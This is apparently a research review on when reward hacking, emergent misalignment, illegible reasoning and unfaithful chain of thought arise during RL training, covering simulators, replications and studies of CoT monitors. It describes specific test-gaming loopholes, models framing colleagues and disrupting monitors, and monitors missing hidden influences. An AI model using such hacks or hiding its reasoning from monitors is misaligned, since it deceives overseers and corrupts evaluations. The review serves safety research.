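Deng and colleagues wanted to predict the onset of hacking before training began. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks only how often the model's answers to each problem are correct, hacks or "other" (failures), and not the model's weights. For correct answers and hacks, it stores Z, the logarithm of their frequency relative to "other" before training, and Δ, the change in that logarithm since then. The share of each behaviour is proportional to e^(Z + Δ), with "other" fixed at 1.

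Suppose a model starts by solving a problem in 20% of rollouts, hacking in 1% and failing in 79%. If Δ reaches 1 for correct answers and 5 for hacks, the model then solves the problem in 19% of rollouts, hacks in 53% and fails in 28%. Correct answers become slightly rarer even though training reinforced them, because hacking grew much faster.

At each step, the simulator draws a batch of rollouts from the current shares and compares each reward with the others on the same problem, as GRPO does. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the update is

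Δ_(t+1) = (1 + ηA_t)·Δ_t + ηb_t

where η is the learning rate. The term b_t adds a new push towards or away from a behaviour, and A_t strengthens or weakens the change so far. Both depend on the batch, and both can carry an effect from one problem to all the others. SimHack learns the size of these effects from real runs. The selection equation adds the same amount to the log-odds at every step, whereas here the amount depends on what the model happened to sample.

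The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes. To test the predictions, they ran each of the eight recipes ten times. To see how well real runs would predict other real runs, they also repeatedly split each set of ten in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median onset of the other.

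| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
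| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

All ten runs of a recipe started from the same model and used the same problems in the same order, so chance alone made the medians of two groups of five runs differ by 23.5% on average, or 47 steps for an onset at step 200. Single runs would differ more. The true average may be higher than 23.5%, because the recipe with the lower learning rate contributes an error of zero. Probably none of its runs reached 50%, so all of them received the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

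SimHack predicted real runs better than other real runs did, but the test gives the simulator an advantage. When ten runs are split in half, putting later runs in one half leaves earlier runs in the other, which makes each half a worse predictor of the other. If the researchers had used means instead of medians, predicting from the mean of all ten runs would have given exactly half the error of predicting one half from the other, or about 12%. SimHack's 11.3% error is therefore about the best result this test can show.

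### What brings the onset forward

A higher rate of hacking before training doesn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate could take substantially longer to reach a 50% hacking rate, while one that rarely hacked at first could discover the loophole and quickly come to exploit it more often.

The starting rate mattered more in a simpler experiment. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company blog post, describes training Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest while secretly rewarding one word:

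| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" was rare at first and spread slowly, but reinforcement raised its share to 47.7% by step 100, and it was still rising. The rarest words also spread more slowly than the selection equation predicts from their starting shares. Under that equation, the times for "midnight" and "forgotten" both imply an advantage of about 0.23 per step, but "copper" implies 0.13 and "Tuesday" only 0.06. At 128 rollouts per step, the model would at first have written "Tuesday" about once every five steps, so training had few examples of it to reinforce. The starting rates of the three rarest words match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 samples, so these rates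 are uncertain and the order of the words could easily be due to chance.

The two results are compatible, because the forest experiment changed the rewarded word but kept the model and the task the same. When Prime Intellect kept the word "silver" and varied the difficulty of the writing task, the onset ranged from step 38 to step 77. It came earliest when the official task was almost impossible and latest when the model could still gradually improve at it. Models that start with different hacking rates probably also differ in how well they can do the honest task, and that difference could outweigh the difference in starting rate.

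The order of the problems can have as large an effect. Deng and colleagues designed four orderings by hand, selected them with SimHack, and then trained real models on them. Reward hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings. It began earlier when training started with easy problems, possibly because correct answers to the hard problems that followed were too rare to compete with the hack. It also began earlier with more rollouts per problem, since the model had more chances to find the loophole.

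### Misalignment that follows hacking

A model that learns to hack its reward may also start to misbehave in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning pipeline. They told it about the available hacks beforehand, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. Models that learned to use the hacks during reinforcement learning then behaved badly in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone didn't increase misalignment, which suggests that the misalignment began during reinforcement learning.

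Nobody outside Anthropic can examine that model's checkpoints. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore repeated the experiment with open models in March 2026. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion. Their coding tasks had the same three loopholes as Anthropic's:

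- an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds
- a command that ends the program with a success code before the tests run
- a file that rewrites the test report so that every test appears to pass

When the prompt described the hacks and included a request not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. When about 70,000 synthetic documents were the models' only source of information about the hacks, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds tested, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

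The effect on misalignment was much less consistent. After training on the documents, Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 65% of trials with one seed and 39% with the other. It disrupted a monitor in 4% of trials with the first seed and 10% with the second. Rates on the two remaining tests were below 8%. Control runs without working loopholes also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it is less clear how much of Olmo 7B's increase came from hacking. The increase in the 32-billion-parameter model was smaller but statistically significant.

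Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B significantly more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. Someone who tested these models only at the end would blame reinforcement learning for misalignment that had partly begun earlier.

Both teams tried inoculation prompting, a mitigation in which the training prompt permits the hack so that the model doesn't learn to associate hacking with being bad. In the open replication, Olmo 7B learned to hack fastest when the prompts encouraged it. Runs with inoculation prompts also had the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, although Golechha and colleagues describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's.

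Two problems arose that would affect anyone trying to date the onset of misalignment. One of the original automated judges mistook garbled text for strategic reasoning, so it would have recorded the onset of misalignment even if training had only made a model incoherent. It was replaced with a stricter judge that ignores gibberish and confusion. The other problem was that hacking could start twice. In one run, Olmo 32B learned to hack, collapsed until it earned almost no reward, and then learned to hack again more robustly. Under the usual definition, onset is the first rise, but under a rule that requires the behaviour to last, it might be the second.

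The team released model checkpoints so that others can study these changes, including checkpoints from the runs in which the model stopped mentioning the hack in its chain of thought. However, they measured misalignment at every checkpoint in only one run. For the others, they chose a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so those results can't show whether misalignment rose with hacking or after it.

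More varied training doesn't necessarily make the misalignment worse. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a diverse set of hackable coding tasks. Both models learned to hack, and the hacking generalized to differently structured tasks. GPT-OSS 120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought, but neither model became egregiously misaligned.

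### Models that already have rules against it

Developers usually train a model to follow rules before giving it reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later rewards contradict those rules. They taught GPT-OSS 20B a constitution (a document describing how it should behave) that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

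| Model | Harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS 20B | 82% | About the same as the next row |
| With character training | 60% | About the same as the previous row |
| With character training, and continued reward for following the constitution | Not stated in the main results | 65% |

The original model gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before the training. Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Both kinds of model had passed 50% by step 60, so a 50% threshold puts the two onsets in the same interval, while a 70% threshold would separate them. Character training slowed the change about as much in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the delay doesn't seem to come from that rule.

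The models differed most clearly in their reasoning. By the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The share was 34% for the original model, which often gave no justification. Developers can read this reasoning, so they could count how often it appears at successive checkpoints. Khursheed and colleagues report the shares for the end of training, so it is unclear whether the excuses appeared before the harmful answers or developed alongside them.

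In a second experiment, they trained the models on hackable coding tasks. The original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to hack too. On another set, built from real software repositories, three AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks. If a monitor misses more hacks in one model than in another, the first model's hacking will seem to start later even if it doesn't. The experiments used one small model and one character-training run per constitution, so these effects could differ considerably in size elsewhere.

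### Earlier in an answer and earlier in training

Some studies report that activations reveal reward hacking earlier than outputs do, but "earlier" can mean earlier within one answer or earlier in the training run. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) studied timing within an answer in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three small models on examples of reward hacking and fine-tuned control versions on ordinary instructions. They then trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder latents to tell the two versions apart, token by token.

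The signal was strongest near the start of the chain of thought in Llama 3.1 8B and near the end in Qwen2.5 7B. A monitor could use an early signal to stop an answer before the user sees it. The results don't show when in training the model learned to hack, because the study compared finished models trained on different proportions of hacking examples, not successive checkpoints of one run.

The signal might not be specific to hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their classifiers to recognise which version of the model was writing, and narrow fine-tuning can leave traces on unrelated text. A classifier could therefore respond to those traces from the first token, before the model has done anything resembling a hack.

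*Breaking Bad* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether a model represents its task as going badly, which requires no examples of hacking. The measure rose with the number of failed attempts mentioned in the text, but not with the number of seconds a test had taken, which was irrelevant. This paper, too, describes a model's state just before a hack, not at an earlier stage of training.

The best evidence on timing across training comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained several open models on coding tasks with the same three loopholes as Anthropic's. They showed every checkpoint the same set of problems with proposed solutions, and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

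The three scores rose in that order, all before hacking became sustained. Checkpoints that rarely hacked but scored highly tended to hack often later. The researchers also found directions in the activations that corresponded to the three abilities, and removing these directions together reduced hacking while largely preserving coding accuracy. When they temporarily rewarded only real solutions, hacking subsided, and the outputs alone would have suggested that the model no longer tended to hack. The scores stayed high, however, and hacking returned quickly once the researchers restored the flawed tests.

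This gives early warning within a training run, but it depends on knowing what to look for. The test set included examples of the hacks, and the researchers calculated each activation direction at one reference checkpoint and kept it fixed. If a concept had a different direction earlier in training, as many did in Pythia's pretraining, its measured onset would be later than its actual onset.

Isolated hacks can also appear before any reasoning about hacking. In an example from Beigi and colleagues, at step 40 the model used the object that compares equal to everything and treated this as a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure, and by step 140 it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

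EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes the same pattern in GPT-OSS 20B, which the research group fine-tuned on exploits instead of training it with reinforcement learning. They searched the reasoning before each successful exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits found | Share with no such words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

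The first exploits looked accidental and deliberate ones came later, which undermined the group's attempt to estimate very low exploit rates. They started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and reduced the count according to how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, this method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, because the method measured deliberate exploits when most were accidental. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would become common, although the test mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

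### A task in which every step can be checked

Reward hacking is easier to label than reasoning, because a program can run the code and check which tests it passes. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which a program can also check every reasoning step. The model has to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter using fixed rules. If one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a".

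They trained a small transformer on such single steps and then gave it reinforcement learning with a reward only for reaching the target. The harder problems needed more single steps than the model's 256-token limit allowed, so it had to find shortcuts. Their program sorted every step into one of four types:

- **Primitive:** one rule, applied once.
- **Macro:** several rules in sequence, such as "bae" directly to "a".
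- **Parallel:** several independent rules at once.
- **Spurious:** a step that no combination of rules allows.

To judge whether a strategy was new, the researchers compared the trained model's success in 16 attempts with the original model's success in 1,024. The original model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate on them was below about one in 11,000 (at 95% confidence), though not necessarily zero.

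Primitive steps dominated successful answers at first. Macro use began to rise around iteration 5,000, the discovery of new macros peaked around 10,000, and macros overtook primitive steps around 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later still. Even with perfect labels, the choice of measure can therefore shift the date of the "new strategy" by thousands of iterations. Abdulsalam and colleagues also saw that the model increasingly reused macros it had already found, which a plot of accuracy would not have shown.

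Reinforcement learning produced far fewer spurious steps than fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers. They explain this with the way GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem. If n of G rollouts succeed, and a kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO favours that step when

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive. Suppose that two of four rollouts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages the step. Fine-tuning sees only the successes and copies it.

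Models whose pretraining rarely included several reductions in a row never reliably developed macros, so training time alone doesn't explain why macros appeared late. Qwen3-4B also learned shortcuts for simplifying logical circuits and applied them to new variables, so the result isn't limited to tiny models. But nobody can sort the steps of ordinary written reasoning as cleanly as the steps in these experiments, and the token limit was meant to create a need for shortcuts.

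### Known and unknown hacks

When the hack is known and a program can detect it, researchers can date its onset in a finished run to within a few steps. With 256 independent rollouts per step, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points when the true share of rollouts with the hack is 50%. In Prime Intellect's run, that share rose from almost nothing to about 50% in roughly 20 steps, or 2.5 points per step, so chance would typically shift the step at which the measured share crosses a threshold by only a step or two. Predicting the onset in the next run of the same recipe is much harder, as the differences between Deng and colleagues' repeated runs show.

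A developer who gets a detector only after training can still find when reward hacking began by using it to label saved rollouts. If only checkpoints were saved, the developer has to sample from them again, and the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely the start can be dated.

A detector for one hack may fail when the model finds another. When Beigi and colleagues blocked some loopholes, the model moved to those that remained. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to override the test program in training went on to hard-code visible test answers on a different set of problems. Qwen3-8B hacked those problems 3% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. A search for overridden test programs would have missed the hard-coding, and a comparison of three training stages can't show when the rate rose during the reinforcement learning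 run.

Developers can sometimes estimate when a hack began without knowing what it is. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the share of solutions that passed the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The gap shows roughly when something went wrong. Side effects can also help date a hack. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the word "iron" became 20 percentage points more common because the model started to write a different kind of story. But rewarding "copper" changed almost no other words, so a hack that fits naturally into the task might leave no such trace.

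The start of strange reasoning is harder to find with either method, because even a complete set of tests would show no gap if the answers stayed correct.

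## Experiments on when written reasoning stops being readable

A model's reasoning can become unreadable while its answers stay correct, so researchers have to measure the text itself to find when this change began. Sullivan and Koller define language drift mathematically and test for it in small models.

### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller compare a model with an imaginary reference: the reasoning and answers that people would write in response to the same prompt. Language drift is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over prompts. For one prompt it is

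LD = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / π(z, y)]

where z is a chain of thought, y is an answer, P is how likely people are to write the pair, and π is how likely the model is to write it. Nobody can calculate P, so the definition is useful for proofs but not for measurement.

A model with higher drift in this sense can still be easier to read. The formula weights each text by how often people write it, so it measures how much a model avoids what people write rather than how much it writes what they wouldn't. A model that writes gibberish half the time and exactly as people do the rest of the time has a drift of log 2, or 0.69. If people solve a problem in two equally common ways and a second model uses one of them 99% of the time, its drift is 1.61, although every word is ordinary English.

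### The three theorems

In their proofs, Sullivan and Koller define an RLVR run as any series of checkpoints in which the average reward never falls. They show that drift can grow without limit in such a run by taking the starting model and mixing in a growing share of a policy that writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. This increases the drift without lowering the reward.

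This proves that extreme drift is possible under an outcome reward, but not that it is typical. Sullivan and Koller constructed the series by hand, and nothing in the proof suggests that ordinary weight updates would follow it. They acknowledge this and cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

They also prove that supervised fine-tuning can only make a model drift so far, provided that the model's error on the example data never rises above its starting value. This limit depends on the examples and the starting model and could be high, so a particular fine-tuned model could drift further than a particular RLVR model.

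Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers can't constrain drift without constraining performance, and that monitoring may therefore become harder as models improve.

However, the proof works because people make mistakes. An ideal model always gives the best answer, so it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, and its divergence from them is infinite. Suppose that people get a question right 80% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model writes the same reasoning as people do before each answer, but makes fewer mistakes:

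| Model's error rate | Language drift |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 1.34 |
| 0.0001% | 2.26 |

The drift keeps growing as the error rate approaches zero, even though the reasoning is as readable as human writing. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a high reward requires illegible text.

Sullivan and Koller accept that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift, but argue it still counts. If a model copied people's failed reasoning on a hard task and then gave the right answer, it would have to be using their words in a new sense. This is a fair point about tasks that people never solve, but if people sometimes succeed, the model could write their successful reasoning more often. The theorem also doesn't establish how much reward a model would lose under a given cap, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it experimentally.

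### Thirty runs on three small models

The theorems don't predict when drift will happen, so Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that it depends on whether the model can already do the task. If it can, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing good behaviour more common, and its wording should hardly change. If the task is new to the model, the model has to find new behaviour during training, and new wording may appear as a side effect.

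They tested this on base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, using GSM8K maths problems. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They ran each combination with five seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

The base models didn't stop after answering a question. They went on to invent and answer new ones, and the automatic check used the last answer it found. Sullivan and Koller therefore counted how often a base model's first answer was right, as a sign of what it could already do:

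| Model | First answer right, before training | Last or only answer right, before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The first two columns have no responses in common, so adding them shows that Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before RLVR. Roughly two thirds of its gain under RLVR came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve far fewer problems beforehand, so the hypothesis predicts drift in those two but not in Qwen.

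### Guessing the answer from partial reasoning

Since nobody can calculate drift directly, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. For each selected checkpoint, they:

1. Generated a chain of thought and an answer for each test problem.
2. Cut the chain of thought off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through.
3. Gave each fragment to three small chat models, without the original problem, and asked them to guess the final answer.
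4. Counted how often the guess matched the answer the original model gave, whether or not that answer was correct.

They repeated the test using the other four seeds of the same model and training method as readers, in place of the chat models. Accuracy might affect legibility, so they compared both the best checkpoints from each method and pairs with similar accuracy. The table summarises the difference between the two methods across all cut-off points. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow than the fine-tuned reasoning.

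| Readers | Checkpoints compared | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chat models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three chat models | Similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Other seeds | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Other seeds | Similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The results match the prediction. But Qwen is the only model in the study that could already do the task, and it also differs from the others in many ways, such as its pretraining data.

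The drift was also mild. One Llama model described the price of grooming a dog as "the cost of the dog", and another wrote "2 - 25 = 23" when it meant 25 − 2. A person can follow both. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a sample of GPT-5's reasoning that contains a much stranger line, "Ear illusions", and they acknowledge the difference.

The test may exaggerate the effect of RLVR. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, a style the chat models may well have seen before. A model also scores lower if it reaches the answer late in its reasoning, however clearly it writes. But the test could miss some illegible text, because language models can read things that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite a study in which researchers compressed text until people couldn't read it, yet language models could still use it almost as well.

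RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma trained with different seeds understood each other's reasoning less well than fine-tuned versions did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model trained on the same data might be unable to monitor its sibling. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for drift itself. Fine-tuned models all imitate the same examples, so they should find each other easy to read. And in all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, RLVR's disadvantage was smaller when the readers were siblings than when they were chat models. The two tests used different prompts, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the smaller disadvantage could mean that the runs shared some of their new habits.

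These experiments don't show when the reasoning stopped being readable, because the researchers tested only one or two selected checkpoints from each run. To find out, they could run the same test on every saved checkpoint and choose a threshold, such as a ten-point fall in the readers' success rate. If the runs do drift in different directions, the reasoning would probably become unreadable at a different training step in each.

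### Does new learning make reasoning harder to follow?

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo 2 1B through 13 RLVR checkpoints on GSM8K. Before training, the model already solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during training. Classifiers trained on its activations to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones did well at the final answer token but hardly better than chance on the reasoning steps. This fits the idea that training on familiar tasks leaves reasoning largely unchanged, although the study measured activations and not legibility.

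*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks and tested whether another model could recover the answer from Qwen's reasoning. This became harder on 17 of the tasks, but easier on those where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This broader comparison is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that drift is a side effect of learning something new, because drift would then seem most likely on the tasks with the largest gains.

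A large gain in score doesn't prove that a model learned something new. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, Qwen gained 59 points on GSM8K, mostly by learning to stop generating text. A better test would estimate how well the model could do each of the 40 tasks before training, then check whether legibility fell most on the unfamiliar ones.

Stronger models may also be harder to read for other reasons. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) measured how well weaker models could use the reasoning of stronger ones, and found that the best-performing models were among the least legible. The study compared different finished models, so the low legibility could come from their training or simply from steps that a weak reader can't follow.

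### Language mixing

DeepSeek's R1-Zero often switched languages within one response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a reward for consistent language during reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the R1 report, quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation" in performance.

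Sullivan and Koller point out that the drop in performance is consistent with their third theorem. This is weak support, since almost any additional objective could reduce performance on the main one. They are also unsure whether language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too.

Language mixing would be one of the easiest changes to locate in training. A program can count Chinese characters in English-language reasoning, so a developer with saved rollouts could measure their share at every training step without an AI judge. A higher share would not necessarily mean the reasoning was less readable, because a reader who knows both languages may have no trouble with it.

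### Disputed evidence of illegible reasoning

Jose's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported much stranger text in open models. It tested R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on difficult science questions and used GPT-4o to grade how illegible their reasoning was. A bad hosting set-up contaminated the R1 scores. Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped a model reach its answers, and QwQ's accuracy fell when he cut off its reasoning at the point where it became illegible.

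That suggests the text was useful, but the cut removed everything after the first illegible passage, including any readable reasoning. A control that cut the same amount from readable chains of thought would help separate the two effects.

The rerun in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* suggests that R1's garbled text wasn't helping much. With the new host, R1's rate of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29% overall, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been most illegible. Jose replied that illegible reasoning could still be better than none, even if readable reasoning is better still. He had also drawn 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found little overall link between legibility and accuracy. He thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the choice of host, but wasn't confident.

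*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a LessWrong post by the user lbernick, also failed to reproduce the R1 result, finding no similarly garbled text in new R1 samples. GPT-4o gave the original samples consistent scores when it graded them again, so the grader hadn't changed. But different AI graders disagreed with one another, even with the same prompt. Models also received worse scores for switching languages coherently or being confused about a problem, although a monitor can understand both.

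A developer who compares legibility across checkpoints would therefore have to keep the grader, hosting software and sampling settings the same. Jose noted that a low temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens less random, also reduced illegible reasoning. The developer would be wise to compare each checkpoint's accuracy with its accuracy during training, since an unexpected drop could be the first sign of a faulty set-up.

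### Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful

Even a perfect legibility test would miss reasoning that reads well but omits what determined the answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) therefore score legibility and coverage separately in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output.

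In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how faithful models' reasoning was during reinforcement learning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints and, when a model used a hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. Faithfulness improved early in training, then levelled off well below full faithfulness. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites the study as evidence that rewarding outcomes raises accuracy without making the reasoning faithful. On this measure, the models were already unfaithful when reinforcement learning began.

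Other studies disagree about whether written reasoning becomes more or less faithful during training. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally declined during reinforcement learning in models that process images as well as text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that faithfulness rose throughout post-training in Olmo 3 and was highest in the 32-billion-parameter Think model after extended reinforcement learning.

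These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. The study of image models used an AI judge to assess the reasoning, while the Olmo study measured how much a model's explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour. A model could become more predictable in general and still hide its use of a hint. Researchers who report when unfaithful reasoning begins in training therefore need to specify which kind of unfaithfulness they measured.

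### Unfaithful reasoning about chess

The data a model sees before reinforcement learning can affect whether its reasoning becomes unfaithful. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play chess. One learned mainly to give the best move immediately. The other learned mainly to predict a line of four to six moves by alternating players and how much that line would change the evaluation of the position. Both then trained on chess tasks with reinforcement learning, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether their moves followed from their reasoning.

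Both versions became much better at chess, but the best-move version's reasoning became unfaithful. In one example, it discussed moving its king and rooks, then played b2b3, which it hadn't mentioned. The reasoning of the version trained on lines of play remained largely faithful. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the best-move version had learned to choose moves internally but not to explain them in words, so its reasoning may have been an attempt to justify a move it had already chosen.

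The share of chess moves in the model's reasoning that were legal rose from 48% to 83%, so a reader who checked only whether the reasoning made sense as chess would have thought it was improving. But its average score for reasoning quality fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10. That score combines faithfulness with effectiveness and efficiency, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness alone fell.

The judge's faithfulness scores correlated with those of two human experts at 0.68 and 0.43, which is good enough to detect a large change but probably not to show when a small one happened. The published comparison also covers only the models before and after reinforcement learning, so the best-move version could have stopped following its own reasoning early or late in the run.

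### A monitor across reward-hacking checkpoints

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested several checkpoints from within reinforcement learning runs. They used the reward-hacking checkpoints that Golechha and colleagues had released and looked for a different kind of hidden influence.

The researchers asked each checkpoint to write Python code using a software library of its choice, then repeated the request with a casual remark criticising the library it had chosen, such as a complaint about how its developers treated contributors. If the checkpoint switched libraries, a monitor based on GPT-5 read its reasoning and judged whether the remark had played a role. The researchers told the monitor which remark to look for.

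| Model | Reinforcement learning steps | Monitor detected the influence | Switched library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 75% | 41% |
| Olmo 7B | 20 | 75% | 28% |
| Olmo 7B | 100 | 42% | 28% |
| Olmo 7B | 480 | 50% | 33% |
| Olmo 7B | 1,000 | 33% | 19% |
| Olmo 7B | 1,200 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 200 | 93% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 350 | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 400 | 92% | 59% |

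If onset is defined as the first checkpoint where detection falls below 50%, Olmo's onset came between steps 20 and 100. With a 30% threshold, it came between steps 1,000 and 1,200. GPT-OSS never fell below either threshold.

Duzan and Stickland warn that the samples at each checkpoint were small, and describe Olmo's decline as suggestive rather than conclusive. The detection rate counts only the cases in which the model switched, so its samples are even smaller. Duzan and Stickland don't give the counts, but if Olmo had switched 12 times at step 100, five detections would produce the reported 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 72%. That range includes the rates at every other Olmo checkpoint except the 75% at the first two, which is just outside it, so the evidence that the rate declined overall is stronger than the evidence for when it declined.

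The falling number of switches could also explain part of the decline. Suppose 10% of requests would lead to a different library by chance. Up to 76% of Olmo's switches before training could then be due to the remark, but only 55% at step 1,200. Even a perfect monitor would therefore detect fewer influences at the later step. Duzan and Stickland screened the tasks for stable default choices, which should limit this effect, and on these assumptions the effect wouldn't account for a fall to 25%.

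The prompt can matter as much as the training. In the same coding test on seven finished reasoning models, the monitor detected 93% of influences. When a system prompt told the models to treat non-technical remarks as background noise, the rate fell to 57%, even though the weights had not changed.

Duzan and Stickland also caution that a reward-hacking run may not be a good place to look for this kind of bias, and call for a replication with more checkpoints and larger samples. Scoring the legibility of the same rollouts would also help. If the reasoning stayed readable while detection fell, Olmo had probably stopped mentioning the remark. If legibility also fell, that would suggest the monitor could no longer follow the text.

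## Developers' records of monitorability during frontier training

Developers of frontier models can run tests like Duzan and Stickland's on checkpoints that nobody else has. OpenAI has published several such results on monitorability, which it defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated or relied on a hint.

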